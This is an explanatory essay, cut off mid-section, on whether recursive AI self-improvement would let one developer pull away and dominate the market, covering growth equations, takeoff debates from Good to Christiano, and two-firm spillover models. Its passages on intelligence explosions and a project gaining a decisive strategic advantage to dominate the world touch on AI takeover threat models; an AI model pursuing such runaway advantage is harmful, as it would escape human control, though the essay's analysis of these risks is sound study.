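# Does the Leading AI Model Pull Away? The Fast-Takeoff and Winner-Takes-the-Market Argument and the Evidence

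## The argument step by step, and who has made it

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI capability rises much faster than before because AI systems have taken over part of the work of improving AI. According to a well-known argument, such a takeoff will have a single winner because a better model makes its successor easier to build. The developer with the best model would therefore improve fastest, pull away from its rivals and end up with the market. The core idea goes back to the 1960s. Writers on AI risk developed it in the 2000s and 2010s, and by 2023 at least one company had used a version of it in a pitch to investors. Critics point out that the leading companies' models became closer in capability between 2023 and 2025.

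Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for the underlying loop, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then contribute more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the term whether people still do almost all the work, AI does all of it, or the split is somewhere in between, and he includes loops whose gains soon fizzle out. Recursive self-improvement can therefore occur without causing a fast takeoff, which is a rise in capability large enough to compress years of progress at the earlier pace into months or less.

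### How developers build and improve a frontier model

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Most are large language models, networks of many billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first and longest phase of training, computers feed the network huge amounts of text and adjust the parameters until the network predicts well what comes next. The developer then trains it further on worked examples, people's ratings of its answers, and tasks with checkable results, such as programming problems, before releasing it to users.

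A developer can make its next model better by using more computing power, gathering better data or finding better methods. Finding better methods takes people with ideas and computers to test them, usually in small trial runs before a large one. The computing power for these trials, called experimental compute, matters later in the argument because AI systems that produce ideas don't automatically provide the computers needed to test them.

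AI already contributes to several parts of this process. Ord's examples include AI that found better procedures for training neural networks, AI that designed a faster way to multiply matrices (a basic operation in these systems), and AI that writes code for its own successors.

### The five steps

The argument from this loop to a single winner runs as follows.

1. Better models raise research output. A developer's staff get more AI research done with the newest model's help than they would without it.
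2. The gain outruns the growing difficulty of research. Easy improvements tend to come first, so later ones cost more effort, and progress keeps speeding up only if the extra research output more than covers the rising cost.
3. The gain stays with the firm that owns the model. Rivals cannot get equivalent help by renting the model, copying its outputs, hiring its makers or reading their papers.
4. The firm's lead over its rivals therefore widens.
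5. The firm turns the wider lead into control of the market. Customers move to it and stay, and rivals cannot hold on with lower prices or specialised products.

The researcher Tom Davidson made a rough calculation, reproduced on the blog Astral Codex Ten, that weighs growing research output against the growing difficulty of research. He supposes that 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, so a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. He assumes that by the time AI can match those researchers, a doubling will take a hundred times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. But training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so the developer could then run 100 million AI researchers on a tenth of the computers it had used for training. Davidson estimates that the next doubling would take about a month, though dividing 4 million researcher-years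 by 100 million researchers gives about two weeks.

The calculation assumes that 100 million AI researchers could all work usefully at once, which sceptics doubt. Large training runs take months and new chips need factories, so the first few thousand AI researchers might do all the available work while the rest wait for results. Whether progress speeds up depends heavily on how many could work usefully at the same time.

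The argument so far doesn't show that one company will pull ahead. If three firms each have a research assistant of about the same quality, all three speed up. If only one firm has built such an assistant but sells access to it, its rivals' engineers can use it to write their own training code. In either case, capability could rise quickly across the industry while the lead changed hands every few months. That would be a takeoff with no single winner. *How far can AI jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes much the same distinction. It argues that feedback effects are easy to find, but that it is an open question whether one is large enough for a single machine to permanently overtake the rest of the world economy.

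A single firm can win only if it keeps its gain, so the argument depends on how much of that gain spills over to rivals. Spillover happens when the leader's progress makes rivals' progress easier, for example through publication, staff moves or training one model on another's outputs. If enough of the gain spills over, the loop can run at full strength without putting the leader further ahead.

"Further ahead" can refer to time or to capability. A lead in time is the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's present level, while a lead in capability is how much better the leader is today. If a field gains one unit of capability a month, a leader three months ahead has a lead of three units. If the whole field speeds up tenfold, the same three months become a lead of thirty units, so the follower faces a much stronger competitor even though it is no further behind in time. Ord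 has this effect in mind when he warns that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all dynamic more likely.

Even a large lead in capability does not guarantee that a firm will win the market, because buyers may not need the best model or may prefer a cheaper one that suits their work. A firm could also come to control the market without a takeoff, through ordinary advantages of scale.

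### Where the argument came from

The argument's feedback loop comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). His reasoning covers research output and acceleration, but not competition between the machines' owners.

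Competition became central to the argument in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the subject on a blog. The exchange was later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson opened with an imaginary business plan in which a company called UberTool Corp has found a set of tools unusually good at improving one another. The company plans to keep the main improvements to itself and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

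Hanson then gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart led a team devoted to that idea, and in 1968 he publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without displacing much. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users. A single firm working in secret would miss most of them.

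Hanson also listed conditions that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The lead is larger when past wins make the next win easier or when designs depend on a few crucial choices, and smaller when information leaks, standards are shared or competitors depend on one another's inputs. If each competitor can find its own niche, several may survive. He thought that farming and industry had produced much less lopsided outcomes than earlier transitions in the history of life, mainly because information had become leakier. His list, which long predates the companies people now apply it to, is a good checklist for the steps from keeping the gain to controlling the market.

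Yudkowsky based his case on a feedback loop in which an AI redesigns itself and so gets better at redesigning itself. He argued that human brains have produced ever better science, but science has not redesigned the brain, so the intelligence making the improvements has stayed roughly fixed. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, compared the loop to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of spending it. He expected the process either to peter out quickly or to go "FOOM", his word for an explosive rise, because a gentle rise would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He declined to give numbers and thought that no mathematics could predict the trajectory quantitatively.

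Yudkowsky treated whether one project or the whole economy would take off as a separate question, which he called locality. In the comments on Hanson's list, he accepted every factor and added some of his own. One was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, which he thought helped explain why Engelbart had failed where human brains had succeeded. Another counts against locality, since more than one actor can in principle use a good design unless patents prevent it. So even the leading advocate of an explosive loop treated a firm's ability to keep its gains as a claim that needed its own argument. According to the recap in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson instead expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over decades.

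In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the single-winner outcome its standard name, "decisive strategic advantage." A project has this when its technological and other advantages are large enough to let it dominate the world completely. Bostrom argued that the chance of this depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between projects. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks and the nearest rival is months behind, the leader completes it before the rival begins. If it lasts many years, several projects may go through it at the same time. A company could control a market without coming near world domination.

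In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano challenged the idea of a sudden break. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, will be preceded by a slightly worse version with almost as large an effect on the world. The first full AGI would then arrive in an economy that weaker systems had already transformed, and its owner would face rivals equipped with those systems. Christiano thought this reasoning had a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He considered the best argument against him to be the jump from chimpanzees to humans, a small biological change with enormous consequences. He found the analogy weak because evolution was never selecting for the ability to do science,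 whereas developers would be trying to make every intermediate system useful.

Christiano's "slow takeoff" is faster than the name suggests. He defined it as the economy doubling over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. At recent growth rates, the world economy takes more than twenty years to double. Davidson, who belongs to the same gradual school, forecasts that AI will go from being able to do 20% of jobs to 100% in about three years, and that greatly superhuman systems will follow within another year. Much of this scenario would count as a fast takeoff under the definition given above. The two schools disagree about whether there will be a sudden jump, and about how much change weaker systems will have caused before the strongest arrive.

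### The version for investors, and the counterclaim

In 2023, fifteen years after Hanson's imaginary business plan, the argument appeared in a real one. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was seeking $5 billion over two years. AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) described its pitch deck, which the news site TechCrunch had obtained. Anthropic planned to spend a billion dollars on a model called "Claude-next", ten times more powerful than the AI of the day, which the deck described as a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". In the deck's most famous line, also made public through the press, Anthropic predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025/26 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch in later cycles.

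This statement of the argument is unusually useful because it gives dates. It is also a claim about the lead, and it allows for more than one company at the front. But a document meant to raise money is weak evidence for its own forecast. Yudkowsky had remarked in 2008, in reply to the UberTool story, that venture capitalists have a motive to exaggerate how neat their projects are. Anthropic also differs from UberTool, Hanson's imaginary firm, in an important way, because it sells access to its models, while UberTool kept its tools for its own use.

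The best-known counterclaim came from David Sacks, a technology investor who was then White House special adviser for AI and crypto. On August 9, 2025, he wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* reported. He said doomers had predicted that the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, pull far ahead of the others and soon become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he argued, the leading models were clustering around similar benchmark scores, and companies kept leapfrogging one another with each release, which he said should not be possible in a rapid takeoff. He also said models were specialising in areas such as coding, mathematics or personality, rather than one model becoming all-knowing.

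Sacks also wrote that five major American companies were competing at the frontier, though Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, found it unclear which five he meant. Sacks estimated that open models offered 80 to 90% of the capability at 10 to 20% of the cost, and he expected much of the value to go to companies building specialised applications. He added that people still had to set the models' goals and check their output. He called the situation "Goldilocks" but cautioned that the race was dynamic enough for things to change, and that the market might still shrink to a few players once the investment boom ended. The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the post with approval in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*. Cowen wrote that he was pleased with OpenAI's new model, GPT-5, but that it did not support the more extreme scenarios, whether destructive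 or utopian.

Clustering and leapfrogging are observations about the lead, but Sacks also used them to draw a conclusion about the self-improvement loop. Most of the later dispute is about that inference.

### Measuring the lead, and the rest of the evidence

Any claim about clustering requires placing models on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, does this using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. No single benchmark is useful for long, since early models score near zero on a hard one and later models score near the maximum on an easy one, and few models have taken all the same tests. Epoch therefore fits a statistical model that gives each AI model one capability number and each benchmark its own difficulty. It picks the numbers that best reproduce the known scores, much as an examining board compares pupils who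 sat different papers. The scale has no natural zero, so a score 10% higher does not mean a model is 10% more capable. Differences in points are still meaningful, and one can convert them into time by measuring how long the frontier took to advance by the same number of points. A single score also doesn't show whether a model is much better at some kinds of task than others.

The Arena rating comes from people's choices. A visitor to the Arena website types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A formula like the one for chess ratings turns the votes into scores. Leaving ties aside, the expected chance that model A beats model B is

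P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64% of votes, and a lead of 20 points about 53%, which is barely distinguishable from a coin toss. Voters judge what they can see in an answer to their own request. A model could become far better at running research experiments and gain little here, because hardly anyone asks for that.

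Both scores cover only models that outsiders can test, so neither includes a stronger model that a company keeps for its own researchers. Both are mainly evidence about whether the lead widens, and the other steps in the argument need other kinds of evidence.

| Step | Evidence that bears on it most directly |
|---|---|
| Better models raise research output | Controlled tests of people working with and without AI; tests of AI doing research tasks; company records and staff surveys |
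| The gain outruns the growing difficulty | Mathematical models of the loop; statistical estimates of the returns to research; data on experimental compute |
| The gain stays with the firm | Case histories of how followers caught up; evidence on publication, staff moves and copying of outputs |
| The lead widens | Gaps between models on the ECI, the Arena rating and single benchmarks over several years; theory on races between firms |
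| The lead becomes market control | Market shares, prices and how readily customers switch |

These kinds of evidence also differ in strength. A mathematical model shows what follows from its assumptions, so it is only as good as the estimates that go into it. A controlled test can isolate the effect of AI help, but usually on tasks much shorter and more clearly defined than real research. Developers' testimony is hard to replace because outsiders mostly cannot see what happens inside their laboratories, but developers also have products to sell and regulators to persuade. Gaps between models are comparatively easy to measure but harder to interpret, because a gap that stays narrow may mean that AI adds little to research, or that it adds a great deal and rivals soon benefit too.

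## Mathematical models of the feedback loop

Most mathematical models of recursive self-improvement build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, as part of a theory of growth in which new ideas get harder to find. To apply it to AI, let A stand for software efficiency, meaning how much AI capability a developer gets out of a given amount of computing power. If a job that needed 1,000 chips last year needs only 500 today, A has doubled. As Ord writes it, the equation is

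rate of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

where L is the amount of research labour and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. Researchers working at the same time repeat some of one another's work and have to coordinate, so λ is at most 1. With λ at 0.6, doubling the staff raises output by only about 52%. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. With β at 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate the same staff can achieve by about 24%.

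A research staff of fixed size therefore produces ever slower percentage growth, and steady growth requires a growing staff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have followed this pattern.

### When AI supplies the research labour

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L, and gathering the constants into a single k, gives

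rate of improvement in A = k × A^λ × A^(1 − β) = k × A^(1 + λ − β).

The power 1 + λ − β is the growth exponent, p. If p is 1, A grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. The percentage rises over time if p is above 1 and falls if p is below 1.

Since p = 1 + λ − β, it exceeds 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, which means the ratio λ/β exceeds 1. This ratio is the returns to research, r. To see why, suppose that a human research staff grows by a steady percentage each year. The growth rate of A then settles at λ/β times the growth rate of the staff, where the effect of adding staff balances the effect of ideas becoming harder to find. Each doubling of research effort therefore brings λ/β doublings of efficiency. Researchers can estimate the ratio from the years when people did the work, and then use it to ask what would happen if AI took over.

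The letter r means different things in different papers. Ord uses it for the exponent p, while Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use it for the returns to research. Confusing the two would mislead a reader about how fast growth speeds up, but not about whether it does, because both have their threshold at 1.

### A worked example

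Under full automation, each doubling of software efficiency after the first takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, p is 1.2 and each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes about 10.4. With λ at 0.3 and β at 0.5, p is 0.8 and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long, so the second takes about 13.8 months.

| Doubling | Length if p = 1.2 | Total time if p = 1.2 | Length if p = 0.8 | Total time if p = 0.8 |
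|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 1.0 years | 12 months | 1.0 years |
| 2nd | 10.4 months | 1.9 years | 13.8 months | 2.1 years |
| 5th | 6.9 months | 3.9 years | 20.9 months | 6.7 years |
| 10th | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | 41.8 months | 20.2 years |
| 20th | 0.9 months | 7.2 years | 13.9 years | 101 years |

When p is 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 7.7 years. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line at that point, called a vertical asymptote or singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The usual view is that the equation could fit well for a while, perhaps across a huge range of capability, and then stop fitting.

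In the accelerating case r is 1.5, and mistaking it for the exponent p would put the asymptote at 3.4 years instead of 7.7. Nor does r alone determine the pace. If λ were 0.3 and β were 0.2, r would still be 1.5, but p would be 1.1 and the asymptote would be almost 15 years away.

The fading case is a counterexample to Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. With p at 0.8, every generation of AI builds a better one and A keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Good's conclusion needs a further premise about how quickly research gets harder, which he doesn't supply. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection and add that a shortage of some other input could also stall the loop.

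The example also weakens Yudkowsky's expectation of either a quick fizzle or an explosion. He was right that steady growth requires p to be exactly 1, but growth can speed up or fade slowly when p is above or below 1. After two doublings, the accelerating case is only about three months ahead of the fading one, and an observer with noisy data might not be able to tell them apart.

Even a fading loop could cause a fast takeoff, because switching from human to AI labour would sharply increase L. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. If research labour rose a thousandfold, with λ at 0.3 and β at 0.5 as before, progress would at once become about eight times faster. A doubling that used to take a year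 would then take six or seven weeks. Each later doubling would take longer than the last, but the first five, which would have taken five years at the old pace, would still fit into about ten months. This calculation assumes that so many AI researchers would have enough computing power for their experiments.

### When AI does only part of the work

In the simple model, more efficient software gives the developer more AI researchers of the same quality. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion or labour explosion, and says that nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion. He regards the simple model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also spend some of their effort on making their successors smarter.

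By contrast, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that quantity cannot always make up for quality. If it could, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading researcher, which the paper finds implausible. Its model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all, from efficiency, the research output per unit of computing power on those tasks. I think this qualifies the lower bound, because extra copies help only with tasks that at least one copy can do.

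Cunningham and colleagues let people and AI share the work. They describe the loop with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. Two paths lead from today's software efficiency to the rate at which it improves:

- Efficiency affects further research directly, because earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder. In Jones's equation this elasticity is 1 − β.
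- Efficiency raises AI capability, and more capable AI speeds up research. The strength of this path, which they call the core feedback loop, is the product of its two elasticities.

Efficiency progress accelerates without any growth in staff or computing power when the contributions of the two paths add up to more than 1. Suppose that β is 0.4, so the direct path contributes 0.6, and that 1% more efficiency gives 0.6% more capability, while 1% more capability speeds up research by 0.5%. The core loop then contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, for a total of 0.9, and progress fades. If AI took over more of the research and the speedup rose from 0.5% to 0.8%, the core loop would contribute 0.48, the total would be 1.08, and progress would accelerate.

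Because the elasticities multiply, one low elasticity weakens the whole feedback loop. An AI that is very good at research adds nothing to the loop if its discoveries don't make the next model more capable. Nobody agrees on a unit of AI capability, but this doesn't affect the product of the elasticities, because stretching the scale raises one and lowers the other by the same factor.

The condition can also be written using two more numbers: how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, and how strongly capability responds to software efficiency. The product of r and these two numbers must exceed 1. In the simple model with full automation, the two numbers multiply to 1, so only r matters. While people still do much of the work, the two numbers can multiply to well below 1, so an r above 1 is not enough. This is one reason Chan and colleagues can cite central estimates of r above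 1 while Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration puts today's loop below the threshold.

### Bottlenecks and temporary spurts

Elasticities can change as the loop runs. They tend to fall when research needs several inputs together and only some of them are growing. If AI writes code and analyses results but lacks the judgement to choose promising projects, human judgement becomes the scarce input. Research could also be limited by the supply of good data, or by the compute available for experiments, for running the AI researchers or for training the next model.

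Training compute can limit the feedback loop. In an extreme case described by Cunningham and colleagues, capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where T is training compute. Better methods raise A, which increases capability only while A is below T. Once A reaches T, further discoveries don't raise capability until the developer has more training compute. Some evidence suggests that progress in practice has also favoured large training runs. But this may be because growing computing power led researchers to look for methods suited to large runs. If the supply of computers stopped growing, they would have reason to look for methods that work better in small runs.

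AI will probably help with some parts of model-building more than others, which could produce a burst of rapid progress that then stalls. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use one unit of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's computing needs tenfold reduces the total from 2 units to 1.1. Another tenfold cut reduces it only to 1.01. Overall efficiency can never more than double, however much AI improves that one process. Rapid progress also ends when a method nears its theoretical limit. For instance, code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can get at most twice as fast.

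An acceleration might also stay narrow. The loop needs AI that is good at improving algorithms, and success at that work can be tested quickly and clearly. Customers and the wider economy need many other abilities, which are harder to test and may depend on data the loop does not generate. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which feed back into AI research, from broad ones, which raise economic output, and only the narrow ones appear in the condition for accelerating software efficiency. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, probably in software, mathematics and similar fields, though they say it could spill over into broader abilities. A developer with only a narrow acceleration could pull ahead in AI research well before it had much more to sell.

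### Loops through revenue and hardware

The models discussed so far assume a fixed supply of computers. In practice, a developer with better models earns more and can buy more chips to train better models, run more experiments and operate more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this already happens at individual firms, and that it can speed up progress without visibly affecting the economy as a whole. The loop from capability to revenue to training compute and back does not require better algorithms. It is slower than the software loop because chips and data centres take time to build.

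*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends Jones's approach to a network of research fields, such as software and hardware. In the model, progress in one field makes research in another more productive. Higher output also pays for further research, which adds an economic loop. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, when these loops together overcome diminishing returns.

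Two linked fields can accelerate even if neither could alone. Suppose the total elasticity is 0.7 within software and 0.6 within hardware, which puts them 0.3 and 0.4 below the threshold of 1. Both accelerate if the product of the links between them exceeds the product of these shortfalls, 0.12. If 1% better software speeds up hardware research by 0.4%, and the reverse link is equally strong, the product of the links is 0.16 and both fields accelerate. With links of 0.3 each, the product is 0.09 and progress in both slows.

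In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. They also found that bottlenecks do not prevent this outcome if further tasks are automated fast enough. The six-year figure depends on the values they chose and on automation proceeding as they assumed, so it is less robust than the finding about bottlenecks.

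*Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, gives rough odds that each of three loops could sustain acceleration: about 50% for software alone, about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for the production of more chips. These odds are judgements rather than outputs of a model. They also suggest a trade-off, since the loops with better odds depend on factories and equipment that take years to build. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, the economists Trammell and Korinek are more confident about automated production than about automated research. They conclude that machines that could build more machines would raise economic growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up that increase but might not cause it alone.

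### Vertical asymptotes and the time around the loop

In the simple equation, any growth faster than exponential leads to a vertical asymptote. Ord shows that this is a side effect of using a power of A. For example, if each AI researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, A would grow faster than any exponential but stay finite at every date. With a smooth equation, only a narrow range of cases combines faster-than-exponential growth with a finite A at every date.

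The range becomes much wider once the model allows for the time that improvement takes. An AI system has to find a better method, and the developer has to test it and usually train a new model before the gain can feed into the next round. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time. Suppose the generation time is always six months and each generation squares the last one's capability score, so that the scores run 10, 100, 10,000, 100 million and so on. This is far faster than exponential growth, but there is no asymptote, because only a limited number of generations fit into any period and each has a finite score.

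An asymptote requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough that the total time stays finite. If the first trip takes 12 months and each later trip takes half as long as the last, infinitely many trips fit into 24 months. If the trips instead take 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on, their lengths also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, so the total time grows without limit. Capability must also grow without limit, though the gain per trip doesn't have to increase. Ord considers it highly unlikely that developers could bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero.

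Training time is one obstacle. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more, although developers might shorten the cycle by training more efficiently or by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training. In the example with p at 1.2, the eleventh doubling takes three months. To stay on the curve after that, developers would need shorter cycles or more than one doubling per cycle. But software efficiency would have risen about a thousandfold by then, so this limit could prevent the asymptote and still allow a fast takeoff.

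Ord suggests that growth might instead start at the pace of human research and speed up as automation shortens the loop. Once the loop could get no shorter, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, then level off as room for improvement ran out. Growth may never enter the phase that the simple equation describes near its asymptote. He adds that even a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would deliver a decade of progress every year.

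The shape of such a curve depends on the measure. If a model's Arena rating rose by the same number of points every year, progress would look linear, but the model's odds of beating a fixed opponent would grow exponentially. Some measures can even become infinite without anything remarkable happening. If a system stops making mistakes on a set of tasks, its average time between failures becomes infinite, while its score only reaches 100%.

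### A threshold that speed does not reveal

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats the loop somewhat like an epidemic. In an epidemic, the reproduction number is how many people each infected person goes on to infect, and an outbreak grows when it is above 1. Burtsev's version measures whether a small gain in AI's research ability leads to a larger or smaller gain in the next round of development:

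reproduction number = (share of the gain that gets through × boost to research) / rate at which research gets harder.

The share that gets through can be small even if the AI is very capable, for instance when its code fails evaluation or its ideas go untested for months for lack of experimental compute. It can also be high in a laboratory where people still do much of the work, provided they check and adopt the AI's contributions efficiently. The reproduction number equals λ/β, the returns to research, if AI does all the research, nothing is lost, and λ and β stay constant.

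A developer's general pace of research does not appear in the formula. More staff or computing power brings new discoveries sooner, but it also uses up the easier ones sooner, and in Burtsev's basic model the two effects cancel. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that AI has started to drive its own improvement. Observers can also miss the point at which it does, because just above the threshold a gain grows so slowly that it looks like ordinary progress.

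Above the threshold, the length of the development cycle limits how fast a gain can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, an extra gain in capability can double no faster than about every ten months, however much the developer spends. Halving the cycle would halve that time. This result agrees with Ord's emphasis on generation time, although Burtsev reaches it differently. Burtsev also shows that self-amplification ends if research becomes hard enough near the limits of a given approach, unless a new kind of architecture moves those limits.

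The models can show what a self-sustaining acceleration would require, but not whether real AI research meets those requirements. That depends on quantities that have to be measured, mostly inside companies. Even good measurements would leave some doubt, because the total elasticity may change after it is measured. A bottleneck may bring it from above 1 to below 1, and further automation may raise it if it starts below 1. Ord therefore treats a measured elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and recommends tracking how the elasticity changes and how short the generation time could become.

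Passing the threshold also does not imply that one company will win. When Burtsev extends the model to several developers, improvements that circulate among them can move the whole industry past the threshold even if no developer could pass it alone.

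## Theory on whether the leader pulls away

In 2026 the South China Morning Post summed up a common belief that the first country or company to achieve recursive self-improvement will gain a lead nobody can close. Adding a second firm to the growth equation shows what that would require.

### Two firms with the same growth law

Suppose two firms each improve at a rate of k × A^p, where A now stands for the firm's capability, and k and p are the same for both. The follower passes through the same levels as the leader at the same speed, only later. If it starts four months behind, it stays four months behind, whatever the value of p.

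The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's can still change, because a firm's percentage growth rate is k × A^(p − 1). The ratio grows if p is above 1, stays constant if p is 1 and shrinks if p is below 1.

In an invented example, p is 1.5, k is 0.7 a year, and the leader starts at a level of 1.0 and the follower at 0.8. The equation then has a simple solution, in which 1/√A falls by 0.35 a year for each firm. After 2.5 years the leader is at 64 and the follower at about 17. The ratio of their levels has grown from 1.25 to about 3.8, but the follower is still about four months behind. With p at 1 the ratio would have stayed at 1.25, and with p at 0.5 it would have fallen to about 1.12.

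Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* applies the same reasoning to national economies. If growth is faster than exponential for long enough, the country that starts ahead could eventually produce more than 99% of world output, though Forethought thinks this would happen only if the country tried hard to achieve it.

The lead in time grows only if the firms differ in something besides their starting dates. Suppose p is 1 and the leader has more computers, so its k is 0.8 while the follower's is 0.7. The follower then falls behind by a further 1.7 months every year. A lasting advantage in resources is enough to cause this, even if the feedback loop is no stronger than ordinary exponential growth.

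Another difference is that a lead measured in months doesn't depend on the scale used to measure capability, which makes it easier to trust than a ratio of scores. Squaring every score would raise a ratio of 1.25 to 1.56 without any change in the firms, but a four-month lead would still be four months.

### When the follower learns from the leader

So far the follower has learned nothing from the leader. Now suppose that spillover closes the gap between them at a rate of s a year. If L is the leader's level, F is the follower's, and the gap is the logarithm of L/F (roughly the percentage difference when the firms are close), then

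yearly change in the gap = k × (L^(p − 1) − F^(p − 1)) − s × gap.

When the firms are near parity, this reduces to a simple rule. The leader's capability lead widens only if

(p − 1) × the leader's growth rate > s.

Suppose the leader is 10% ahead and growing 70% a year, with p at 1.5. Its lead makes its growth rate about 5% higher than the follower's, which adds about 3.5 percentage points a year to the gap. If s is 0.5, spillover removes 5 points a year, so the gap shrinks. Once the leader is growing 140% a year, the same 10% lead adds 7 points a year while spillover still removes 5, so the gap widens.

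In the invented example, the leader's growth rate starts at 70% a year and rises with its capability. It reaches the break-even rate of 100% when the leader's level passes about 2, after roughly ten months. The rule is exact only for very small gaps, and with a starting ratio of 1.25, the turn comes about a month later.

| Time | Leader's level | Ratio without spillover | Follower's lag without spillover | Ratio with s = 0.5 | Follower's lag with s = 0.5 |
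|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 1.25 | 4.0 months | 1.25 | 3.5 months |
| 1 year | 2.4 | 1.40 | 4.0 months | 1.23 | 2.2 months |
| 2 years | 11 | 1.94 | 4.0 months | 1.29 | 1.3 months |
| 2.5 years | 64 | 3.78 | 4.0 months | 1.56 | 1.0 month |

A single model with fixed rules can therefore produce early convergence and later divergence. Someone who watched only the first year would see the follower catching up in both time and capability. After that, the time gap keeps shrinking, but the capability gap grows.

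But divergence is far from guaranteed. If p is 1 or less, any spillover keeps the ratio shrinking. If p is 1.2, as in the accelerating example in the previous section, and s is 0.5, the leader has to grow at a rate of 250% a year before its lead widens, which means doubling its capability about every three months.

The example also holds s constant while research speeds up enormously. Copying might speed up too, since a follower can use AI to study a rival's products or reproduce its results. If s rises in proportion to the growth rate, faster growth no longer helps the leader, and only the size of p matters. Much of the dispute over whether one firm can pull away is about whether s would rise this way.

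### Kokotajlo's argument and its retraction

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made the best-known argument that one project could win even a gradual takeoff. He started from Christiano's expectation that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He judged that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have conquered the world. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the equivalent lead would be between about four months and three years. He thought leads of roughly that length were fairly normal for technology projects.

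Sceptics had told him that a project could pull so far ahead only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. He answered with a toy model in which projects discover innovations and either publish them or keep them secret. Every project can use all the public innovations plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secret innovations can use more than any single rival, even though the others together discover far more. It also innovates slightly faster than any single rival, so its stock of secret innovations grows faster than theirs.

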